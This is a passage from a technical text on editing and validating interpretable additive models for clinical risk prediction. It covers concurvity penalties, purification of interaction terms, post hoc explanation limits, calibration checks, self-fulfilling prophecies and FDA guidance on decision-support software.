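Statisticians call correlation between the curves of an additive model concurvity. It concerns the scores $f_i(x_i)$ that patients receive from each term, not the raw values of the features. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of curves $g_i$, not all zero, and a constant $c_0$ such that

$$c_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) = 0$$

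for every patient. Anyone can add these curves to a fitted model without changing a single prediction, so the data can't determine which set of curves is right.

Checking ordinary correlations between features can miss the problem. In one experiment, one feature was a random number $Z$, the other was its absolute value $|Z|$, and the outcome equalled $|Z|$. The two features are uncorrelated, yet a flexible model can compute the second from the first. The scores from the two fitted curves had a correlation of 0.92. A clinical dataset could have the same problem if it recorded both a patient's temperature and its distance from normal.

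Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training objective. For $p$ features, the penalty is the average absolute correlation between the scores of two terms:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\bigr)\bigr|$$

A setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of the penalty relative to prediction error. In the experiment with $Z$ and $|Z|$, the penalty reduced the correlation to −0.03.

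In another of their experiments, the outcome depended only on the first of two features. When the two were identical, the unpenalized model used both, and the penalized model used just one, without consistently favoring either. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalized model was more likely to use the first. A penalty of this kind would therefore tend to gather the asthma pattern into fewer curves, where it is easier to see and remove. But if wheezing were a close proxy for asthma, the pattern might end up in the wheezing curve.

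On Californian house prices, the penalty raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, which is more than the paper's phrase "without significantly compromising" suggests. But it also made the importance of each feature more consistent between training runs. On three clinical datasets, including MIMIC-II, Siems and colleagues report that a small to moderate penalty lowered concurvity with little loss of fit. The penalty works only for models trained by gradient descent, such as additive models made of small neural networks, so boosted trees can't use it directly. Siems and colleagues leave a version for interaction terms to future work.

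The house-price model also had curves for population and number of households whose contributions largely cancelled out. The penalty shrank both. Such pairs are dangerous to edit. If one term adds 0.8 to a patient's score and another subtracts 0.8, deleting the second because it looks wrong raises a 10% risk to about 20%. The Münster model kept curves for both haemoglobin and haematocrit, which measure closely related properties of the blood, so a reviewer would have reason to check them together.

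An EBM developer can still use the formula as a diagnostic by computing each term's score for every patient, then the correlations between terms. The largest correlations are more useful than the average, because 80 terms make 3,160 pairs and the average could be low even if the terms in a few pairs were almost identical.

Choosing fewer features before training is another common remedy. Charran R and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, used other algorithms to remove redundant features before fitting an EBM. On one dataset they cut 305 features to 20, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 97.8 to 98.3. They used credit data, and a good score doesn't show whether a misleading pattern is gone. By the omitted-variable formula, removing a feature this way shifts its effect onto the remaining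 features.

### Separating curves from heat maps

Heat maps can also hide part of a pattern. Purification moves single-feature effects out of the heat maps by repeated averaging. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The program treats the heat map as a table of scores. It subtracts each row's average, weighted by the number of patients in each cell, from that row and adds it to the curve of the feature that defines the rows. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Predictions don't change, because every amount subtracted from the heat map is added to a curve.

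Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, half of all patients are under 65, and asthma is equally common in both age groups. A model has a flat asthma curve but also a heat map of asthma and age.

| Heat map score | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, before purification | −1.20 | −0.40 |
| No asthma, before purification | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma, after purification | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| No asthma, after purification | +0.04 | −0.04 |

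Before purification, a reviewer who looked only at the flat asthma curve would conclude that asthma had no effect. The asthma row averages −0.80, so purification moves that amount into the asthma curve, where the reviewer can see it. It also moves a small remainder from the columns into the age curve.

Deleting the purified curve still leaves part of the pattern in the model. Younger asthmatics score 0.40 lower than other people their age, and older asthmatics score 0.40 higher. If everyone else has a predicted risk of 10%, younger asthmatics get 6.9% and older ones 14.2%. Their average is 10.6%, so the repair would seem to have worked to an editor who checked asthmatics only as a single group. To remove a feature's effect, an editor must therefore delete every term that includes it, and check the predictions by age group as well as overall.

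Heat maps contain single-feature effects in real models too. EBM training fits the curves before the interactions to prevent this, but Lengerich and colleagues still found it in a model of deaths in the MIMIC-III intensive-care data. Purification barely changed the age curve, but it clearly changed the curve for urea, which appeared in many interactions. Some of the curves also became more jagged after purification, which means noise had been hidden in the heat maps.

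The result depends on which patients the averages represent. Lengerich and colleagues weighted the cells equally, by the number of training patients, or by a mixture of the two, and the urea curve near 50 differed between the versions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) also allows purification with either a simple or a weighted average. A hospital with older patients could therefore get different curves from a model that makes the same predictions.

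*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) describes another method, which fits an additive model to the scores in the heat map and moves the fitted part into the single-feature curves. The fit uses splines, which can't follow a sudden step closely, so part of a jump at a treatment threshold could stay in the heat map. Neither method determines how an effect is split between the curves of two correlated features. For example, purification would not change how an asthma effect is divided between the asthma and wheezing curves.

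### Patterns spread over thousands of terms

Reviewing individual curves becomes less effective as a model grows. The 2015 readmission model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. At the Münster pace of three minutes per term, reading every term would take about 223 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead examined the model's predictions for three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

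One of these patients had a predicted risk of 93%. The four largest terms counted the same hospital stays over different periods: ever, and in the last twelve, six and three months. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the score. None is large, but together they add 1.11, which triples the odds. If a reviewer deleted the largest term, the other three would still add 0.79.

Another patient's top six terms were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues say that these terms triple the odds of readmission, but the terms sum to 1.54, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. They interpret the drugs as signs that a cancer is responding poorly to treatment. The terms could mislead if the hospital's records count a planned return for the next course of chemotherapy as a readmission. Each drug's curve would look medically reasonable, so a reviewer would have to add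 up the terms to notice how much the model relies on them.

Sorting the terms separately for each patient makes a large model easier to read, since Caruana and colleagues estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one person. But reviewers see only the patterns that affect the patients they choose to examine. An effect of −0.5 spread evenly over 50 terms would put only −0.01 in each, and those terms might not rank near the top for any patient. Adding up the effects of related terms, such as all visit counts or all chemotherapy drugs, gives reviewers a better chance of noticing such an effect. Retraining after every suspected artefact would be slow, because fitting this model took two to three days on ten computers.

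### Confounders dropped before fitting

Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that automatic feature selection, which made their model short enough to review, may also have discarded important confounders. Known risk factors such as sex, where the patient was admitted from and drugs that raise blood pressure were available but not selected. The researchers suggest that other features may carry some of this information. Blood loss, for example, usually indicates recent surgery.

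This is the omitted-variable problem again, except that an algorithm dropped the feature and no one saw its curve. If heart surgery patients received closer monitoring and surgery was missing from the model, the curve for blood loss could reflect the benefit of that monitoring. A reviewer would see an odd blood-loss curve but no surgery curve to explain it. One way to look for such cases is to fit a larger model with all the features and compare the curves that the two models share. If a curve changes greatly or reverses in the smaller model, it probably reflects the effect of a feature the algorithm removed.

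### Artefacts inside a feature

An additive model shows how it uses a feature, but not how that feature was computed. The readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes, and developers can increasingly use neural networks to turn a note or an X-ray into a single number. Suppose a network estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and an EBM uses that estimate as a feature. The EBM's curve for the estimate will probably rise steadily, as a clinician would expect, even if the network has learned a misleading pattern.

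*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious patterns, describes pneumonia networks that relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals' X-rays. If an EBM used such a network's output as a feature, the token would affect the EBM's prediction without appearing in any curve. Flattening the curve for that feature would remove the token's effect, but also everything useful the network had found in the image.

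Text can cause the same problem. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a classifier trained on notes from the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays. Notes on healthy patients often mention the examination itself, so the classifier had linked the phrase "chest examination" with the absence of disease. Adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of abnormal cases the classifier recognized by 2.2%. The average effect is small, but the classifier labelled as "no finding" a sentence that plainly stated the examination had found signs of disease. Developers therefore need to test the network or text classifier separately, by changing its inputs, before clinicians review the EBM's curves.

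### Finding unknown patterns in black boxes

A developer who uses a black-box model for the whole task depends on post hoc explanations, which other software produces after training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits that use these explanations have repeatedly found hidden faults in accurate models. We can't tell from these successes how many faults the audits missed.

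Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by adding misleading signals to training images. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on dog pictures, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class that had the signal in training.

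They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction, concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and training-point ranking lists the training images with the most influence. The first two could reveal a tag or stripe if the user already suspected it and tested for it. None reliably revealed an unknown signal, and the blurred background was hard to detect even when the user knew about it. Feature attribution also highlighted tags in networks that didn't rely on them.

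Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who weren't warned about spurious signals gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who were warned, only those using concept activation rejected the models, with a median rating of 2.

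*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. It evaluates explanations by comparing those from models that rely on a spurious signal with those from clean models. A hospital with only one model has no clean version to compare it with, so a measurable difference between the two may not help its staff.

Changing the input directly is often more informative. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a network that recognized tennis rackets partly by the people holding them. When they hid the people, the network's prediction changed 63% of the time, although in one example a map of important pixels had suggested that the person didn't matter. Their method needs an outline of every object in the images, so it can't test for anything that hasn't been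 outlined. They also warn that retraining on the altered images can create a new spurious pattern, because the network may learn to rely on the grey boxes that hide the objects.

An additive model makes patterns in named features easier to find. If the hospital is a feature, a reader can inspect its term without first suspecting a problem or choosing the right patient or image. People can still overlook the pattern, as most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment overlooked the spike at the mean age. And if the hospital's identity enters only through a score that a network computed from an X-ray, the developer has the same problem as with any other black box.

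## Validating the edited model and recording the edits

The held-out test patients received the same care as the training patients, and their records followed the same coding rules, so the test data contain the same artefacts. Measured accuracy can therefore fall after a correct edit and stay the same after a harmful one.

The invented hospital with 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients shows how misleading the test can be. The recorded death rates were 5.75% for asthmatics and 11% for the others, but 20% of the asthmatics would have died under ordinary care. Suppose the hospital needs to know the risk under ordinary care, and its model uses asthma as the only feature.

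| Asthma effect in the model (log-odds) | AUC on held-out records | AUC if everyone had ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| −0.71, as learned | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0, deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.70, correct for ordinary care | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Evaluating the three versions on the held-out records ranks them in exactly the wrong order. A real model has many other features, so the differences would be smaller but in the same direction.

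The AUC can also miss a bad edit. If an edit changes the scores of 0.5% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors, it affects about 1% of the pairs that the AUC compares. Even if the edited model ranked all of those pairs wrongly, the AUC could fall by only 0.01, which is about the sampling error in the pneumonia test set. An edit that shifts every score equally doesn't affect the AUC. For example, if a developer deletes a term and then sets the constant 0.5 too high, that error could raise a predicted risk of 5% to 8%.

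Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on the training and test sets as secondary, and say that an edited model needs testing in its intended use. This testing takes time and exposes patients to the model, so a hospital should first run quicker checks that don't use the model in patient care.

### Checks before deployment

The team should run the old and new models side by side and decide in advance which results would stop deployment. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

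| Check | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Old and new scores | Anyone outside the edited range gets a different score that nobody intended |
| Calibration | Predicted and recorded deaths disagree among unaffected patients, or the affected group changes in a way the reason for the edit doesn't explain |
| Decision threshold | Patients move towards less care and the reason for the edit doesn't apply to them, or more patients need a bed than the hospital can admit |
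| Subgroups | A group's results worsen by more than the agreed margin, or a group would get less care and has too few deaths to judge |
| Clinicians' test patients | The score would send home a patient whom the clinicians would never send home |
| Later period and another site | A pattern that the editor removed as noise appears again |
| Silent run | Units, missing-value codes or ranges differ from the training data, or the score flags more patients than staff can handle |

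The first check is that an edit to one bin has not changed the score of any patient outside that bin. A program can confirm this in seconds without outcome data, and it will catch mistakes such as an edit to the wrong feature.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, a developer fits a small logistic regression to the outcome, with the model's total score $s$ as the only feature:

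$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,s$$

In a well-calibrated model, the slope $b$ is close to 1 and the intercept $a$ is close to 0 (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026, *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*). For the group that an edit affects, dividing predicted deaths by recorded deaths is simpler.

The expected ratio depends on why the team made the edit. If the edit removed noise or a coding error, the recorded outcomes are still the right target, and the ratio should stay near 1 or move closer to it. If the edit removed confounding by treatment, the ratio should move further from 1. For example, if an edit gives the 1,000 asthmatics the same 11% risk as everyone else, the model predicts 110 deaths where the records show 57 or 58, a ratio of 1.9. The team should calculate the ratio it expects before looking at the result.

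This discrepancy is much smaller in the overall figure. If only a tenth of the hospital's patients had asthma, the ratio for all patients would be 1.05. Refitting the model's constant, the standard way to recalibrate for such a gap, would be a mistake here because it would lower everyone's score to offset the asthmatics' extra predicted deaths. Scores for patients without asthma would fall from a correct 11% to about 10.5%.

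This check can detect less in small groups. With 100 recorded deaths, chance alone can move the ratio by about 20% in either direction, and with ten, by about 60%. The pneumonia edit for ages over 100 affects 28 patients, which would be far too few for a useful ratio.

**The decision threshold** determines whose care changes. In the earlier example of isotonic regression, the edit lowered the predicted risk of 100 patients from 15.4% to 13.6% and raised that of 300 others from 13.0% to 13.6%. If the hospital admitted patients above a threshold of 15%, the edit would change the decision only for the 100, who would no longer be admitted. At a threshold of 13.3%, it would change the decision only for the 300, who would now be admitted. The team therefore has to count how many patients cross the hospital's intended threshold in each direction, and have a clinician read some of their charts.

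Zhang and colleagues also recommend decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. Its measure is the net benefit:

$$NB = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ the number flagged who had the outcome, $FP$ the number flagged who did not, and $p_t$ the cut-off. Net benefit is calculated from the same recorded outcomes, so it is not an independent test of usefulness. At a 10% cut-off in the invented hospital, the unedited model has a net benefit of 0.006 on the recorded outcomes and the correct model has −0.018. If everyone had received ordinary care, the figures would be 0.006 and 0.061. Decision curve analysis is suitable for checking an edit that removes noise, but relying on it would mean rejecting the asthma repair.

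**Subgroup checks** should cover the groups that the edit affects most as well as the usual ones such as sex and age. GAM Changer finds them by comparing how each feature is distributed among the affected patients and among all patients. If $q_{j,k}$ is the share of affected patients in bin $k$ of feature $j$, and $p_{j,k}$ the share of all training patients, the program ranks the features by

$$d_j = \sqrt{\sum_k (q_{j,k} - p_{j,k})^2}$$

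A large $d_j$ means the affected patients are unusual in that feature. The program can then show accuracy for only one category of one feature at a time, so a problem confined to diabetic women over 85 would need a separate analysis. The team should also keep features the model doesn't use, such as sex in the Münster model, so it can check those groups.

**Test patients** are short invented cases that clinicians write before they see the edited curves, noting whom they would admit, whom they would send home and who is sicker than whom. Someone other than the editor should write them. Two patients who differ only in the asthma flag make a poor test, because the difference in their scores can be read directly from the asthma term. A better pair differs as real patients do, for example when one has asthma, wheezing, some chronic lung disease and a count of other diseases that is one higher,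 and the other has none of these. The difference between their scores then combines all the terms that might still hold part of the pattern, including the heat maps. These cases don't depend on past outcomes, so they are one of the few checks that can favour a correct asthma repair. However, they test the model against the same medical beliefs that led to the edit.

Data from a later period can show whether a bump was noise, or whether an artefact came from a coding rule that has since changed. Zhang and colleagues describe a strict chronological split as common practice for keeping test information out of training. Data from another hospital can expose patterns that depend on local habits. For either test, the developer has to apply the edited tables unchanged, which the Münster team did not do in its American test. Neither test exposes confounding by treatment if doctors in the new data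 also treat asthmatics early.

Some developers release a model before this stage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Its developers built it from data on 52,554 patients in MIMIC-IV and released it as a web tool. Its AUC was 0.745, which Zhang and colleagues call modest for clinical use. They also list external validation and subgroup analysis among the things the project still needed.

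In a silent run, the hospital's computers calculate and store a score for each new patient, but nobody treating the patient sees it. This tests the model on live data, where a nurse may enter a normal heart rate as 75 even though the training data recorded it as 0. It also shows how many patients the score would flag in an ordinary week. Because nobody acts on the score, care doesn't change, so the edited asthma term will still appear to predict too many deaths.

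A silent run can rarely last long enough to judge how the model performs on a small group. At a death rate of 5.75%, a hospital would need about 1,740 patients with asthma to record 100 deaths. The 78 hospitals in the pneumonia data averaged 182 patients each, with or without asthma, and about 20 of those died. The hospital should still keep the stored scores and outcomes, because those outcomes are the last that the model can't have influenced.

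### Good accuracy that hides harm

Once doctors act on a score, they change the outcomes used to check it. A model can then harm patients and still look accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat those with the best chance of surviving six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grew. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it helped. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of both tumours, the result might look like this:

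| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

Fifteen more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The AUC rises because their deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They work out when a model is both in a simple setting, where it has one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. Only one group's treatment changes, so one can tell from the change in AUC whether that group did better or worse.

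| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row. The pneumonia project resembles the third row, because every patient in its data was in hospital and the plan was to admit only those at high risk. If a hospital used the unedited model this way and sent asthmatics home, more of them would die and the AUC would fall. In this case the fall would be a correct warning, but it would come only after the deaths.

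In the last row, AUC falls because the model has helped patients. If high-risk patients start getting a preventive drug that nobody got before, fewer of them fall ill, and the model appears to have predicted badly. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would lose that benefit.

Harmful self-fulfilling models can arise with ordinary treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, keeping only treatments that helped on average. Some models caused harm while their AUC stayed stable or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. This happened at moderate effect sizes and without large differences in effect between groups. They also prove that the AUC can't fall after deployment if a treatment helps every group and goes only to patients with a good outlook, however accurate the model was on past data. Good results in an external validation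 therefore don't rule out harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately use a simple setting. Real models have many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, but they leave those cases to later work. They offer their table for checking afterwards whether a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation did harm, and they don't recommend it for planning a new model.

The same argument affects which edits are safe. The physicians who edited the sepsis and pneumonia models preferred to raise doubtful scores because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case, but that holds only if a high score leads to more care. Some scores are instead meant, or have been proposed, to guide decisions to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors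 expect to be futile. Van Geloven and colleagues mention EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery and which some have suggested using to decide whether to operate. If a hospital short of intensive-care beds gave them to the patients most likely to survive, raising the score for pneumonia patients over 100 would make those patients less likely to get a bed. More of them might then die, which would make the edit appear correct in the records.

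### Checking calibration after deployment

Calibration is more informative than the AUC here, but it is easy to misread. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 25% survived, so a calibration check would detect the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple setting, if a model is well calibrated both on past data and after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference. A model that succeeds in improving treatment should therefore lose some calibration.

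An edited model doesn't satisfy the first condition, because an edit like the asthma repair deliberately makes it disagree with past data. Good calibration after deployment could then mean that the edit correctly anticipated the new care. The hospital can distinguish these possibilities by continuing to calculate the unedited score in the background, because that score estimates what would have happened under the old care. If 11% of asthmatics die after deployment and the unedited model predicted 5.75%, they are probably doing worse than before, even though the edited model correctly predicted 11%.

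Like other before-and-after studies, this comparison is weak because patients, other treatments and hospital policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomized trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model. The difference in patient outcomes between the two groups shows whether the model helped.

Such a trial would have to be large. To detect a fall in pneumonia deaths from 11% to 9% with 80% power, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 3,500 in each arm. Patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes, which raises the number by a factor of

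$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per caregiver and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 2, so each arm would need about 7,000 patients. Even then, the trial would test the whole model and not the asthma edit, which affects only a minority of patients. A direct comparison of the edited and unedited models would test the edit, but doctors could hardly agree to use a version they believe is dangerous.

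None of the clinical editing projects described so far, including the one on sepsis, reports what happened to patients after a hospital began using the edited model. The case for editing clinical models therefore rests on medical reasoning and retrospective tests, without evidence that editing improved patient care.

### The edit record

Since the usual accuracy figures can't justify an edit, other people need to be able to judge the reasons for it. GAM Changer's history partly meets this need by saving each edit with its message and a copy of the model's values. One data scientist who tested the program thought this history would help when writing documentation for auditors. Another added their own name to the messages, following their company's practice. A hospital should require this so that someone is accountable for each edit.

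A full record also needs the evidence, the intended use and a date for review. The table shows what the record might contain for the earlier example in which a tenth of patients have asthma.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit; a high score leads to more care |
| Old curve | Asthma −1.00, no asthma +0.11 |
| New curve | +0.11 for both |
| Reason | Asthmatics probably died less often because they received earlier and more intensive care |
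| Evidence | Judgement of two physicians; no chart review yet |
| What would reverse the edit | Charts showing that asthmatics had milder pneumonia on arrival |
| Affected patients | All asthmatics, 10% of the records; typical predicted risk rises from 3.9% to 11.0% |
| Expected effect on tests | More predicted than recorded deaths among asthmatics; no change for others |
| Author and approver | Two named people, at least one of them a clinician |
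| Review | In twelve months, or earlier if the model, admission policy or coding changes |

Developers should store the old curve as numbers, with its error bars and the number of patients in each bin. The old error bars don't describe the edited curve. If the edit follows a rule, such as forcing the curve to rise, a developer can repeat it on every resample of the data and compute new error bars. A hand-drawn stretch of the curve has no error bars, and the graph should mark it so that readers don't mistake it for something the model learned.

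The record should describe the evidence for each edit candidly, even when that evidence is weak. An entry such as "judgement of two physicians" lets a later reviewer know to look for better evidence, whereas "clinically implausible" sounds like a finding but gives them nothing to check. Rejected edits should be recorded too. Otherwise, someone may later remove the low readmission risk the model assigns to dialysis patients without knowing that an earlier reviewer found a good explanation for it.

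A change of use should trigger an immediate review, because the direction of a safe edit may reverse. Retraining should also trigger a review, because new data move the bin boundaries and can shift an effect from one curve to another. A developer therefore can't simply copy old edits into the new model.

Doctors who use the score need a shorter version of the edit record. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to tell users under which treatment conditions the predictions hold. For the edited pneumonia model, that means telling doctors that the score reflects the care past hospital patients received, except for asthma, where the team removed an apparent benefit without estimating the true risk.

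### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 update of the TRIPOD reporting guideline, covers prediction models that use regression or machine learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers following it should report every step in building the model, along with discrimination (how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome), calibration and clinical usefulness. A hand edit is a step in building the model, so a paper that gives only the training method and the final AUC would be incomplete. The most useful report would give results for the model before and after editing, so that readers can see how the edits affected performance. PROBAST+AI, the matching update of PROBAST, also covers how researchers handled the data and the analysis.

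Zhang and colleagues think both documents concentrate on complete methods and risk of bias, and give too little attention to how people interpret a model. They propose three additions:

- a checkpoint at which investigators confirm that explanations make clinical sense;
- a stability test that repeats the explanation on, for example, 1,000 resamples;
- an assessment of whether the most influential features have a plausible causal role.

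The asthma term would probably pass the stability test, since the pattern appeared in several models fitted to the pneumonia data. The other two checks might catch it, but only if reviewers question the direction of the effect, not just whether asthma could plausibly affect pneumonia. The proposal also focuses largely on black-box models with separate explanations, and includes no method for testing a curve that a person has drawn.

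### American rules for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain decision support programs from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the current version of this nonbinding guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing one published on January 6.

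Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes one condition for the exclusion, which is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. An EBM has an advantage here because its curves are the basis for its score. But if the model has been edited, a doctor who sees a flat asthma term would reasonably conclude that asthma made no difference in the data, when a team had removed the difference from the model. To review the basis properly, the doctor would need the display to show the edit and the reason for it.

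Readable curves aren't enough on their own, because readability is only one of several criteria. A hospital that automatically sent home patients who scored below a cut-off would also be relying on the score in the way the condition is meant to prevent. The Münster study of doctors reading curves suggests that some would misread the basis for a score even with all of it on the screen.

If AI software counts as a device, its manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in advance so that the manufacturer needn't file a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025)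 notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

Edits made before the first submission are part of the model under review. For later edits, the plan would probably have to state a rule. A manufacturer could describe in advance how it will flatten any stretch of a curve based on fewer than 20 patients, and which tests the result must pass. "Changes that our clinicians consider sensible" would be much harder to describe in advance, because nobody can assess the impact of an edit they haven't thought of yet. Correcting a newly discovered artefact similar to the asthma pattern may therefore require a new submission, even though the edit takes a minute.

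The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance divided the protocol for changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A hand edit involves no retraining, so performance evaluation matters most, and there a correct repair can appear to reduce accuracy. If a manufacturer promised in its plan never to let the AUC fall, that promise could rule out the asthma repair. The manufacturer would do better to specify separate tests for affected and unaffected patients.

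Monitoring after approval has a similar gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the FDA's earlier guiding principles on machine learning and planned changes, and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. They found that the monitoring in these documents seems to centre on predictive performance. Such monitoring can't detect a harmful model whose AUC stays high, so a hospital that meets those expectations should also track which treatments patients receive and how they fare, especially in the groups whose scores the edits changed.
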